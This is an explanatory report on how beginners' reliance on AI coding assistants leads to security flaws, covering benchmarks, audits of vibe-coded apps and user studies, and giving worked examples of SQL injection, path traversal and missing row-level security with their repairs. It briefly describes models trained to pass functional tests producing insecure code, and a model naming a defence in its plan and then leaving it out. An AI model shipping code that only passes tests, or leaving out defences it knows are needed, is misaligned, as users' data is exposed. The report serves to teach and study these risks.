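# Novice programmers' trust in AI-written code and the security flaws that follow

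## Who are the novices, and what counts as a security flaw?

A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests or writes code for a person to accept, edit or reject. Programmers were the first to use these tools. More recently, people who never learned to program have begun to describe an application in ordinary language and get a working one back, often with a public web address. The application may hold customers' names, messages or payments, and its maker may have no way of telling whether a stranger could read them. Researchers are trying to find out whether beginners' reliance on assistants puts more security flaws into software that people actually use. Some audit AI-written code for defects, some watch people program with and without an assistant, and others ask beginners how far they trust the code or test lessons and tool designs that could make them more careful.

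### From completing a line to publishing an application

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces AI coding tools back to editor features such as IntelliSense, which completed single words of code from the file the programmer had open. Around 2018 TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions learned from public code. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone could ask for code in plain language. Editors such as Cursor gave the model access to the entire project, so it could change several files together. Later, AI coding agents such as Devin and Claude Code could write, run and change code over many steps with little human approval. App builders such as Bolt, Replit and Lovable also put the finished application online.

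Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy by what the tool may do without permission, with the human approving less at each level. At the lowest, the programmer approves every suggestion before it enters the file. Further up, the programmer reviews each set of edits as a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Above that, the tool runs commands and the human approves only the risky ones. Next, the human sees only the outcome, such as a finished app, and at the top the human sets policies and handles exceptions. Jha and colleagues consider two of these steps the most important for security. Once the tool runs commands, a mistake can damage the programmer's own machine, and once the human reviews only the outcome, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the code. The levels describe a way of working, so the same agent can be at different levels for different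 users. For a beginner, approving the outcome usually means clicking through the app to see whether it works.

Vibe coding here means building software by describing it to an AI system and accepting the code with little or no reading. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term in February 2025 for programming in which the programmer gives in to the vibes and forgets "that the code even exists". He had already called English "the hot new programming language" soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The term soon spread to almost any programming by conversation, and Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, keeps the narrower meaning. Many professionals now let a model write all their code but still review it and care about its structure,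 which the entry calls "agentic programming". The narrower meaning is more useful for discussing security because it depends on whether anybody reads the code.

### Three novices and their safeguards

A novice is someone with little programming experience. Novices work in very different situations, and the biggest difference is who or what checks their code before it reaches users.

Students in a first programming course submit their code to a teacher. Their programs normally have no users, so a flaw harms nobody, though the habits the students form may last. Teachers have begun to build their checks around AI. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews and a Flipped Classroom* (2026) describes a course in which students could use AI tools and were interviewed about their code. Almost all of them used AI for at least part of each assignment, mostly to debug or explain code,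 and 27 of the 92 who answered the survey had it write code for them.

A recent bootcamp graduate may join a company where code must pass automated tests and a colleague's review before it reaches customers, so a flaw has to get past someone more experienced. These checks frustrate some of the people they keep out. McLachlan (2026), in *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, writes on the blog of the app builder Replit that almost anyone can now build an app, but staff outside engineering still can't work on a company's core product, partly because they cannot show the engineers that their changes work. The protection depends on how closely the reviewer reads the code, which is harder when an agent's finished work arrives in one large piece.

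The lone publisher is a person who builds an app by chatting with an AI and puts it online without showing the code to anyone. The only checks on that code are whatever the platform runs automatically. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists automatic and scheduled security scanning among recent additions to the Swedish company's app builder. Working without a reviewer does not make someone a novice, since many experienced freelancers do it too. The combination of inexperience and no review makes this case worrying. It is also the hardest case to study, because researchers can recruit a class of students far more easily than the scattered owners of small web apps.

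### How many beginners use these tools

The best figures on people learning to code come from the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 39.5% of the 2,843 learners who answered used AI tools daily, 18.7% weekly and 15.1% monthly or less often, about 73% in all. Daily use was higher among professionals (51%) and highest among developers with one to five years of work experience (56%). Only 13% of learners used agents daily. AI use has since become more routine among programmers generally. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), based on a smaller survey, suggests that early-career developers may turn to AI first where experienced ones still open the documentation.

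These percentages need some caution. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear of the survey through Stack Overflow, and that the question about AI use changed in 2026. The survey probably misses most lone publishers, because a shop owner who has built a booking app by chatting with an AI has little reason to visit a programmers' forum.

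The only figures on these novices come from the platforms themselves. In Lovable's *A first look at the build economy*, 80% of the people building on the platform describe their roles as non-technical. *Lovable* (Stan, 2026), a news report on the same data, notes that nobody has audited them. A job title is also a loose measure of skill, since a founder or designer may have programmed for years. The scale is clearer. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites Lovable's count of over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. By November, Verna, who is responsible for growth at the company, put the figure at 1.2 million new projects a week, or roughly 170,000 a day, in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026). Most projects probably never have users, since about one in nine of the web applications that Deng and colleagues collected was publicly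 online.

### What counts as a flaw

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone read, change or disrupt something they should not be able to. Deng and colleagues cite a recorded case involving sites that Lovable generated. The sites' databases lacked adequate row-level security, the rules that determine which users may read which rows of a table, so attackers could fetch other people's data without logging in.

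An owner could have tested such a site for a week and noticed nothing wrong. Customers sign up, log in and see their own orders, just as the owner asked. The site has functional correctness, meaning that the code does what was asked on ordinary inputs. But a functionally correct site can still mishandle hostile inputs, such as a request from a stranger who skips the login page and queries the database directly. Beginners struggle with this because a missing access rule, unlike a broken button, produces no symptom until someone looks for it.

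Researchers classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security weakness, so they can compare them across programs. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, where a program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types fragments of a command instead of a name can make the database run them. CWE-862 is missing authorization, where a program never checks whether a user is allowed to perform an action. Experimenters often build a programming task around one CWE entry, which makes results easy to compare but doesn't show how often an ordinary request would lead to the same weakness.

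Many studies find flaws by static analysis, which automatically checks code for known weaknesses without running it. It works well for SQL injection, because the program text shows where user input is pasted into a query. It does much worse with access rules, because whether a nurse should see another ward's records depends on what the hospital wants, and the code may not show that. Tools also raise false alarms, so the number of warnings can differ greatly from the number of confirmed flaws. Deng and colleagues used AI auditors, some of them with static analysis tools, and started with 11,150 raw reports on 200 applications. After removing duplicates and checking the rest, they had 1,186 vulnerabilities.

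The most common measure is the flaw rate, the share of programs that contain at least one security flaw. It is simple but coarse, because a program with one minor flaw counts the same as a program with ten serious ones.

### Trusting code and relying on it

People often use "trust" to mean both a belief and a behaviour when they discuss beginners and AI code. Over-trust is believing that code is more secure than it is. Over-reliance is accepting code without the checking it needs, regardless of what the person says they believe.

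Karpathy's post shows that someone can rely completely on AI-written code while recognizing its limits. He wrote, "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," but also called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". That may be reasonable for a weekend toy, which needs little checking, but it becomes over-reliance once the app stores strangers' data. Conversely, a student can be quite wrong about how secure a program is and still do no harm, because the course requires a review that catches the flaw.

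Surveys also suggest that stated trust is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Among learners in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 37% trusted the accuracy of AI output and 44% distrusted it, yet 73% used the tools. The two questions drew nearly the same number of respondents, so at least one learner in six must have used AI while distrusting it. That is reasonable if they check the output, and the trust question was about accuracy, not security. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), where the answers were worded differently, 48% of respondents chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". This is a sensible rule for a professional, but a beginner who follows it will check that the app runs, because that is what they can easily verify.

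Most teaching and tool design is meant to produce calibrated reliance, in which novices accept sound code and check or reject flawed code. Four outcomes are possible, since the code may be sound or flawed and the novice may accept or reject it.

| | Person accepts the code as it stands | Person rejects or repairs the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound code** | Calibrated reliance: time saved, no flaw let through | Under-reliance: effort spent, no flaw avoided |
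| **Flawed code** | Over-reliance: the flaw moves on towards users | Calibrated reliance: the flaw goes no further |

A person can make the right choice about AI-written code by luck. Suppose 70 of 100 suggestions are sound. Someone who accepts all 100 unread is right about 70 of them without exercising any judgement, and their score rises as the model improves. A fairer test compares how often a person accepts sound code with how often they accept flawed code. For someone who accepts everything, both rates are 100% and the difference is zero. The difference is also zero for someone who is equally suspicious of all code, so a warning that only makes beginners accept less of everything has not taught them to tell good code from bad.

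### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about AI and insecure code comes from treating three questions as one.

Testing whether AI-written code has a higher flaw rate than code the same person would write unaided requires comparing finished programs written with and without the assistant. An audit of a model's raw output is not enough, because people also write flaws without help and, as Deng and colleagues note, developers may find and correct a model's mistakes before the software ships. For many lone publishers the comparison is impossible, because they would have written nothing without the tool.

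To find out whether AI assistants make novices' code less secure by a larger margin than professionals' code, we need to compare how much each group's flaw rate changes with an assistant. A high flaw rate among beginners is not enough. If, hypothetically, beginners go from 60% flawed programs unaided to 65% with an assistant, and professionals go from 30% to 45%, beginners still write more flawed programs, but the assistant has raised their rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for professionals. An assistant might even improve a beginner's code, because the unaided version would have been so poor.

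As more people publish software, the number of flawed programs in use can rise even if the share of programs with flaws falls. For example, if 50% of 1,000 programs are flawed, there are 500 flawed programs. If the number of programs grew to 5,000 and the flaw rate fell to 30%, there would be 1,500.

The effect on security also depends on what the new software replaced. An app that replaces a paper notebook exposes records that no remote attacker could reach before, while one that replaces a commercial product swaps one set of possible flaws for another. Lovable gives the example of Nursa, an American company that is retiring ten purchased systems as its teams build their own tools. Whether Nursa's data end up safer depends as much on how well the old systems were protected as on the new code.

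## What flaws do AI models write into code, and how often?

AI models mostly write the same kinds of flaws that people have written for decades, and many are only a line or two long. The three examples below are simplified, but researchers have tested models for each type of flaw or found it in AI-built apps. Each program does what its owner asked as long as its users behave normally.

### Three flaws that an ordinary test misses

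Suppose a small shop wants customers to look up their orders by email address. This Python function builds the database query by joining pieces of text:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT item FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The owner tests it with two orders, one from ana@example.com and one from ben@example.com. A search for Ana's address returns Ana's order and nothing else, so the function seems to work. Then a visitor types this into the email box:

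```text
' OR '1'='1
```

The quotation mark at the start ends the piece of text that the programmer began, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. The finished query asks for every order where the email is blank or where 1 equals 1. Because 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets everyone's orders. This is SQL injection (CWE-89), and the repair is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately:

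```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT item FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value, which the database never runs as a command. The hostile text now matches no email address, so the query returns nothing. An owner could have caught the flawed version by searching for an address with an apostrophe, such as o'neill@example.com, which makes the query crash, but few people would think to try one.

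A file-path check can look careful and still fail. The next function should let customers read documents from one folder and from nowhere else on the server:

```python
import os

FOLDER = "/srv/app/files"

def read_document(name):
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    if not path.startswith(FOLDER):
        raise PermissionError("outside the folder")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
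```

A request for `welcome.txt` returns the welcome document. The function even passes a simple security test, because it refuses a request for `/etc/passwd`, a system file elsewhere on the server. But a visitor can ask for this:

```text
../.env
```

In the joined path `/srv/app/files/../.env`, the two dots mean "the folder above", and `.env` is a file in which many web apps keep their passwords. The path passes the check because it begins with `/srv/app/files`, but the operating system then follows the dots out of that folder to `/srv/app/.env`. Programmers call this path traversal (CWE-22).

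The obvious repair is to work out the real location first and then run the same check. That stops `../.env`, but it still lets a visitor reach a neighbouring folder named `files-private`, because `/srv/app/files-private` also begins with `/srv/app/files`. A sound check compares whole folder names:

```python
from pathlib import Path

FOLDER = Path("/srv/app/files").resolve()

def read_document(name):
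    path = (FOLDER / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(FOLDER):
        raise PermissionError("outside the folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

In the last example, every visible line of the app is reasonable and the flaw is a missing rule. Many app builders let the customer's browser query the database directly. The database has an ordinary table of orders:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders (
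  id      bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  user_id uuid,
  item    text
);
```

The page then asks for the orders of whoever has logged in:

```javascript
// runs in the customer's browser
const { data } = await db.from("orders")
  .select("*")
  .eq("user_id", user.id);
```

The owner creates two accounts, logs in to each and sees the right orders both times. However, the filter on `user_id` runs in the browser, which the visitor controls. The browser also holds the database's address and a public access key, so a visitor can copy both and send the request without the filter:

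```javascript
await db.from("orders").select("*");
```

The database returns every customer's orders. The repair belongs in the database, where visitors cannot change it:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "customers read their own orders"
  ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

Here `auth.uid()` returns the logged-in user's ID, so the database checks each row before releasing it. The page's code stays the same. A policy with the condition `USING (true)` would switch the feature on but still let everyone read every row. The flaw in Lovable's sites was of this general kind, and Deng and colleagues give its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

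### Why models produce such code

Language models learn to program largely from public code, and a lot of that code is flawed. Sandoval (2026) points out in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that a model trained on this code will suggest some of its bad patterns. Database queries built by joining strings are a likely example, since they are common in old tutorials and abandoned projects.

But public code also contains fixes for these flaws, and current models can usually describe them. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on tests by the researcher Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx. When Kabanov asked models for the right defence, they could often name it. In several cases, a model wrote the exact defence into its planning notes and then left it out of the code. So missing knowledge cannot fully explain the flaws. Deng and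 colleagues, who traced flaws in published apps back to the agents that wrote them, also list defects in the agents' memory and objectives, as well as in their knowledge.

Flaws also come from what the request leaves out. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had coding agents build 100 kinds of web application, one of which takes a person's name through a form and greets them by it. The plain version of that request specifies the framework, the port and the look of the greeting, but includes no warning that a visitor might enter code instead of a name. If the app copies that code into the page unchanged, the browser will run it, a weakness known as cross-site scripting. An attacker can exploit this by sending someone a link with the code already filled in. An experienced programmer may treat protection against this as part of any such job, while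 a beginner doesn't know to ask for it. Adding security requirements to the request helps, though how much varies considerably between studies.

Training can also favour code that merely works. Developers of coding models often use test results as the reward during training, so a model learns to produce whatever code passes. If the tests contain only ordinary email addresses, the flawed and repaired versions of the order search earn the same reward. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives an example from Vyper, a programming language whose compiler once mishandled arrays, which are lists of values. The compiler has to copy an array's data before recording its length. If someone swaps the two lines that do this, every functional test still passes, but an attacker can make a program write outside the memory set aside for the array.

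Some evidence suggests that training has improved how well models' code works more than how secure it is. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two generations of Google's Gemini in the same agent software. The newer one solved about twice as many tasks (37.1% against 18.3%), but on tasks that all the tested models had solved, its share of secure solutions was only 1.3 times as high. In two other agent programs, the newer model was less secure. This fits the explanation about rewards but doesn't prove it, because the two Gemini models differ in many other ways.

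Finally, code completion tools use the open files as context and continue in the same style, so careless code makes more of it likely. Security Boulevard's *Crappy code, crappy Copilot* (2022) drew this lesson from a talk by Hammond Pearce and Benjamin Tan, two of the first researchers to test GitHub Copilot for security. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Make Bad Coders Worse?*, Hannaford (2025) compared Copilot's output in a project that followed secure coding practices with its output in a project that had known vulnerabilities, to test whether Copilot continues bad practices or adapts to better ones. The paper's advice to developers includes writing careful prompts and using secure scaffolding, or starting a project from files that already follow good practice.

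This could matter a lot for beginners, who have no sound code of their own to start from. If an agent builds an app's first database query by joining strings and the query works, the owner has no apparent reason to remove it. It will still be in the project when the owner asks for the next ten queries.

### Testing output that nobody has checked

The best-known early figure comes from a 2021 study in which Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios built around the most dangerous weaknesses on the CWE list and collected 1,689 programs. According to Andročec's summary, about 40% were vulnerable. Copilot at that time completed files that a programmer had already started, and the study did not test whether the programs worked. The study is now mainly of historical interest, although people still quote the 40% as if it described current tools.

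Later benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) test both whether the code works and whether it is secure, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by writing a program that does nothing.

In BaxBench, models write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and handles the data. The researchers first test whether the backend works and then attack it with prepared exploits. In the original evaluation of 11 models on 392 tasks, roughly half of the working backends were open to attack. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a newer, smaller set of runs, with 28 backends in each. With one direct request per backend and no reminder about security, 26 backends worked and 17 of those withstood the attacks. When a coding agent did the work, 16 of the 23 working backends withstood the attacks in one web framework, and 18 of 24 did in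 another.

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses larger projects. They found past repairs of vulnerabilities in open-source software, went back to the version before each repair, and deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw. An agent then has to write the feature again from a plain description. The project's functional tests check whether the feature works, and the security tests that came with the repair check whether the flaw is back. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original flawed code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so each of the 186 tasks has at least one flawed solution that would pass ordinary testing.

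The projects average about 236,000 lines of code, and the flaws can be subtle. In one task, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the password check for Django, a widely used web framework. A secure check takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version stopped at once when there was no usable password. Someone testing the login page by hand wouldn't notice the difference, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist.

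In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to put agents in the same position as the programmer who first introduced a vulnerability. They began with 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ software, confirmed which change had introduced the flaw for 254 of them, and ended with 105 tasks from 41 projects. They tested each solution with a program that triggers the original flaw and scanned it for new ones, counting it as secure only if it passed both checks.

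Endor Labs, a company that sells tools for securing code, publishes the most regular results for 2026 models. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The company tests each model inside a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and checks. Compagna (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that the agents are told only to follow security best practices, not that the old code had a flaw. Zhao and colleagues used a similar general reminder. A beginner who never mentions security gives an agent even less guidance.

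| Benchmark | Model or set-up | Date of test or publication | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SecureVibeBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent | 2025 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
| SusVibes, extended | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| SusVibes, extended | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | September 2026 | 87.2% | about 37% | 43% |
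| SusVibes, extended | Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | November 2026 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |
| BaxBench, 28 tasks | One direct request per backend | October 2026 | 93% | 61% | 65% |

Endor Labs excluded 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training data, according to the company's *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (SecPass means that the code works and is secure, and FuncPass means that it works). This lowered the share of working solutions, so the 57% in the last column is not directly comparable with the figures for other models. The exclusion makes sense for the question about beginners, because a model can recall a published fix for a famous open-source project but has none to recall for a new booking app.

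### Have stronger models narrowed the gap?

The measured rate of security flaws depends on who runs the test. Since 2025, Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has tested new models on a set of 80 coding tasks, each of which can be done securely or insecurely. The results have barely changed. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that the models in the 2025 round, which covered more than 100, wrote insecure code 45% of the time. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) put the secure share at about 55%, and its July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), gave an average of 56% over four rounds.

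The latest round is more informative on its own than an average over every model since the first round, which would change slowly even if new models were much better. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, while six others scored between 50% and 53%, slightly below the 55% average of the 2025 round. Veracode compares these scores with the share of code that has correct syntax, now over 95%. But correct syntax only means that the code follows the grammar of its language. All three flawed examples above have correct syntax, and a program that gives wrong answers can have it too.

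Kabanov's tests also found that models wrote working code more often than secure code. They covered two of Google's Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, using 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. Lagonsin reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. On one of the two benchmarks, the model that wrote the most working code came last on security.

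A newer model does not always write more secure code than the one it replaces. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 short requests, repeated each one many times and scanned the resulting programs with two static analysis tools. The tools found nothing wrong in 54% of the programs from Opus 4.8 and 47% of those from Sonnet 4.6, but only 35% of those from the later Sonnet 5 and 31% of those from Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Surikov did not test whether the programs did what was requested, so some of those that passed the scans may not have worked.

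Endor Labs' results give the best evidence of progress. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the share of working code that was secure rose from 14% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 to 20% for Opus 4.8 in May and 43% for Fable 5.1 in September. The change was smaller and less steady in Codex, OpenAI's harness, where the share was 35% for GPT-5.4 in March and 36% for GPT-5.5 in April, then 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Haynes calls the latest rise, from roughly 30% to roughly 42%, a step change, but in Codex the rise was that large partly because GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the two models before it.

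Veracode's July report came out before Endor Labs published these September scores, so it may have missed the improvement. Or models may have improved at large projects, where an agent can read the surrounding code, but not at short tasks. Only a new round of Veracode's tests could settle which explanation is right.

Users may receive more flawed programs than before, even where the share of secure programs has risen. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, 100 tasks produced about 63 working solutions, of which 41 were flawed. With GPT-6 Astra, they produced about 82, of which 48 were flawed. The stronger model wrote more secure code, but many tasks that would have visibly failed with the older model now produced working programs with a flaw. A beginner would have noticed the failures and could not have published them.

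Haynes points out that the functional tests don't show which working solutions are secure. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, and 67 of them were secure. An engineer who spent half an hour on each would need 78 hours to read them all. Haynes estimates this would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for the model's work. Someone who publishes alone usually has no engineer to read the code and can't afford to hire one.

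Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other on the secure share, although different companies built them. Haynes takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in any one model. That is possible, but a few scores from one benchmark are weak evidence of a limit, especially when the share for Claude models had more than doubled since May.

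### Why the percentages differ

The same results can be reported in several ways. Fable 5.1 wrote working and secure code in 37% of all tasks and failed to do so in 63%. Among its working solutions, 43% were secure and 57% were flawed. The 57% is the most relevant to a beginner who accepts whatever runs, because it leaves out the programs that visibly failed. Veracode's similar figure of 56% is the share of code that passed, not the share with flaws.

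Results also depend on the harness, the software a model runs in. *Claude Fable 5 take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that when Endor Labs tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, 19.0% of its solutions were working and secure, compared with 29% in the editor Cursor. A ten-point difference between two models can therefore disappear or reverse if the testers ran them in different software.

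Detection methods miss some flaws and flag some secure code. A security test finds only the flaw it was written for, so a program can pass and still contain another. An overly strict test can also reject a secure solution that differs from the historical repair. Zhao and colleagues reviewed their security tests by hand for this reason, and Endor Labs leaves the strictest tasks out of its scores. Chen and colleagues examined 120 programs flagged by their scanner to measure how often it raised false alarms. They judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless.

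A scanner can also make code look safer than it is if it covers the programming language poorly. Across Andročec's 400 applications, the static tools reported about 7 findings per application for programs in Python and Node.js but only 0.6 for those in PHP, an older language for websites. Andročec explains that the tools covered PHP far less well and that nothing checked its outside packages for known vulnerabilities.

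The choice of tasks probably affects the measured flaw rate most. All these benchmarks consist of tasks in which a security flaw is possible and usually easy to make. A tip calculator with no database cannot suffer from SQL injection, so a flaw rate of 57% on SusVibes doesn't apply to all the code AI models write. The mix of weaknesses tested also affects the result. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that models passed only 15% of its tests for cross-site scripting, so including more of those tests would have lowered the average pass rate.

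BaxBench is the most similar to beginners' work, since more than 96% of the vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues collected were web applications. SecureVibeBench is the least similar because it tests for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. These errors are mainly a problem in languages such as C and C++, whereas app builders usually produce JavaScript or Python, which manage memory automatically. The benchmark most like beginners' work also has the highest secure share, which may be a good sign, although that result rests on runs of 28 tasks each.

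A finished app contains many pieces of code, and one flawed piece is enough to expose it. If, for illustration, each piece had an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw, the probability that an app with *n* pieces had at least one would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40% for 10 pieces and 92% for 50. Real flaws are not independent, because a model that makes a mistake once tends to repeat it in similar places, which concentrates the flaws in fewer apps. But the arithmetic still explains how a model can do fairly well on single tasks while most complete apps have at least one flaw, as Deng and colleagues found when they audited published apps.

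None of these percentages can show that AI models write worse code than people. Every task in SusVibes and SecureVibeBench comes from a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, so the original programmers would score zero on security. An agent that gets 37% of these tasks right has avoided some mistakes that experienced open-source developers made. But that doesn't show the agent is safer than those developers, because the benchmarks leave out the features they wrote securely the first time.

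## Do people with an AI assistant write less secure code?

Benchmarks leave out the programmer, so researchers also give people programming tasks, let only some of them use an assistant, and check everyone's code for security flaws. One team found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks, but the others found little or no difference.

### Five short tasks with a Codex assistant

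The evidence of harm comes mainly from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited students at two American universities and programmers from four companies, and required only that each person could read a simple loop. Two thirds of the 47 people in the final analysis were undergraduates, and 62% had programmed for five years or less. Of these people, 33 were randomly assigned an assistant that ran on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI coding model, in a separate window from which they could copy code. The other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web.

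The participants had two hours for six short tasks, which the researchers introduced as "security-related". The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague. Two researchers graded every answer to the other five tasks for correctness and for security.

On four of the five tasks, participants with the assistant wrote secure code less often than those without it. Two of these tasks involve flaws from the worked examples in the previous section. When participants had to add a student to a database, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. The assistant often built the query by joining strings. In another task, a function had to open files from one folder and refuse all others. The assistant often checked only that the path began with the folder's name, but two dots in the path can bypass that check. One participant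 told the assistant not to open files outside the folder, received this same check and submitted it.

Participants scored lowest on a cryptography task that required them to sign a message so that its recipient could verify who had sent it. Only 3% of participants with the assistant did this securely, compared with 21% of those without it. The usual mistake was using a library with a poor source of random numbers, and the assistant's code often used libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. One participant copied the assistant's code, fixed an error by importing the missing library, wrote tests that checked only whether signing worked, and submitted the answer when they passed.

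| Task | Secure with assistant (33 people) | Secure without (14 people) | p-value for the assistant's effect | p-value needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 0.279 | 0.04 |
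| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 0.254 | 0.03 |

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In simple comparisons of the two groups, several of Perry and colleagues' results are significant: 0.017 for insecure encryption, 0.039 for secure signing, 0.019 for mishandling links that lead out of the permitted folder, and 0.041 for SQL injection.

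These results depend on very few people. The group without an assistant had 14 people, so each person counts for 7 percentage points. In the signing task, one of the 33 people with an assistant gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without one. If one of those three had made a mistake, the p-value would have risen from 0.039 to about 0.15.

Another problem with the SQL injection result is that the paper gives two different figures for the unassisted group. In the text, 7% of their answers are vulnerable to SQL injection, but the results table classes 21% as insecure, which for this task means the same thing. If three of the 14 answers were vulnerable (21%) instead of one (7%), the p-value would be about 0.3.

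The p-values in the table above come from a regression that adjusts for whether people were students, how long they had programmed and whether they had taken a security class. The p-value for the assistant's effect is below 0.05 only for encryption, and that could be a false alarm because there were five tests. If the assistant had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

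Perry and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter limit for the smallest p-values. With five tests, the smallest must be at or below 0.01, the next at or below 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The p-value for encryption, 0.018, is above its limit of 0.01, and no other task's p-value is close to its limit.

When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, a large effect (p = 0.056). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a 72% reduction in the odds to a 2% increase. Harm is more likely than not on tasks like these, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" suggests.

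This assistant also did little to help people write working code. On the encryption task, 67% of people with it wrote a correct program, compared with 79% of those without it, and the signing and database tasks had similar gaps. In later experiments, assistants made people much more likely to finish, so the one Perry and colleagues tested may not represent the assistants beginners use now very well.

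### A shopping list in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write part of a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant that, like GitHub Copilot, suggested code in grey text as they typed. It ran on code-cushman-001, a less powerful model than the one Perry and colleagues used. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions, such as those to add, remove or swap items.

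The researchers looked mainly for memory errors. One student accepted a suggested line of code that copies an item's name into a limited space in memory. The function passed the basic tests, but if a shopper entered a very long name, the program could write past the end of that space. Three of the researchers read all the programs together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and spent about 22 hours marking flaws like this one.

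An ordinary significance test is a poor way to show that an assistant is harmless, because it assumes there is no difference, and a study can fail to find one simply by being too small. Sandoval and colleagues instead used a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the assistant makes the code worse by more than an agreed margin and requires good evidence to reject that assumption. Medical researchers use the same test to show that a new treatment's side effects are acceptable.

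In symbols, let μ₁ be the average number of flaws per line of code with the assistant and μ₀ the average without it. The assumption to reject is

μ₁ > 1.10 × μ₀

The 10% margin is relative. If unassisted students wrote 100 severe flaws in 10,000 lines, the margin would allow up to 110 from assisted students in the same number of lines. Sandoval and colleagues borrowed this margin from medicine and acknowledge that software security has no accepted margin.

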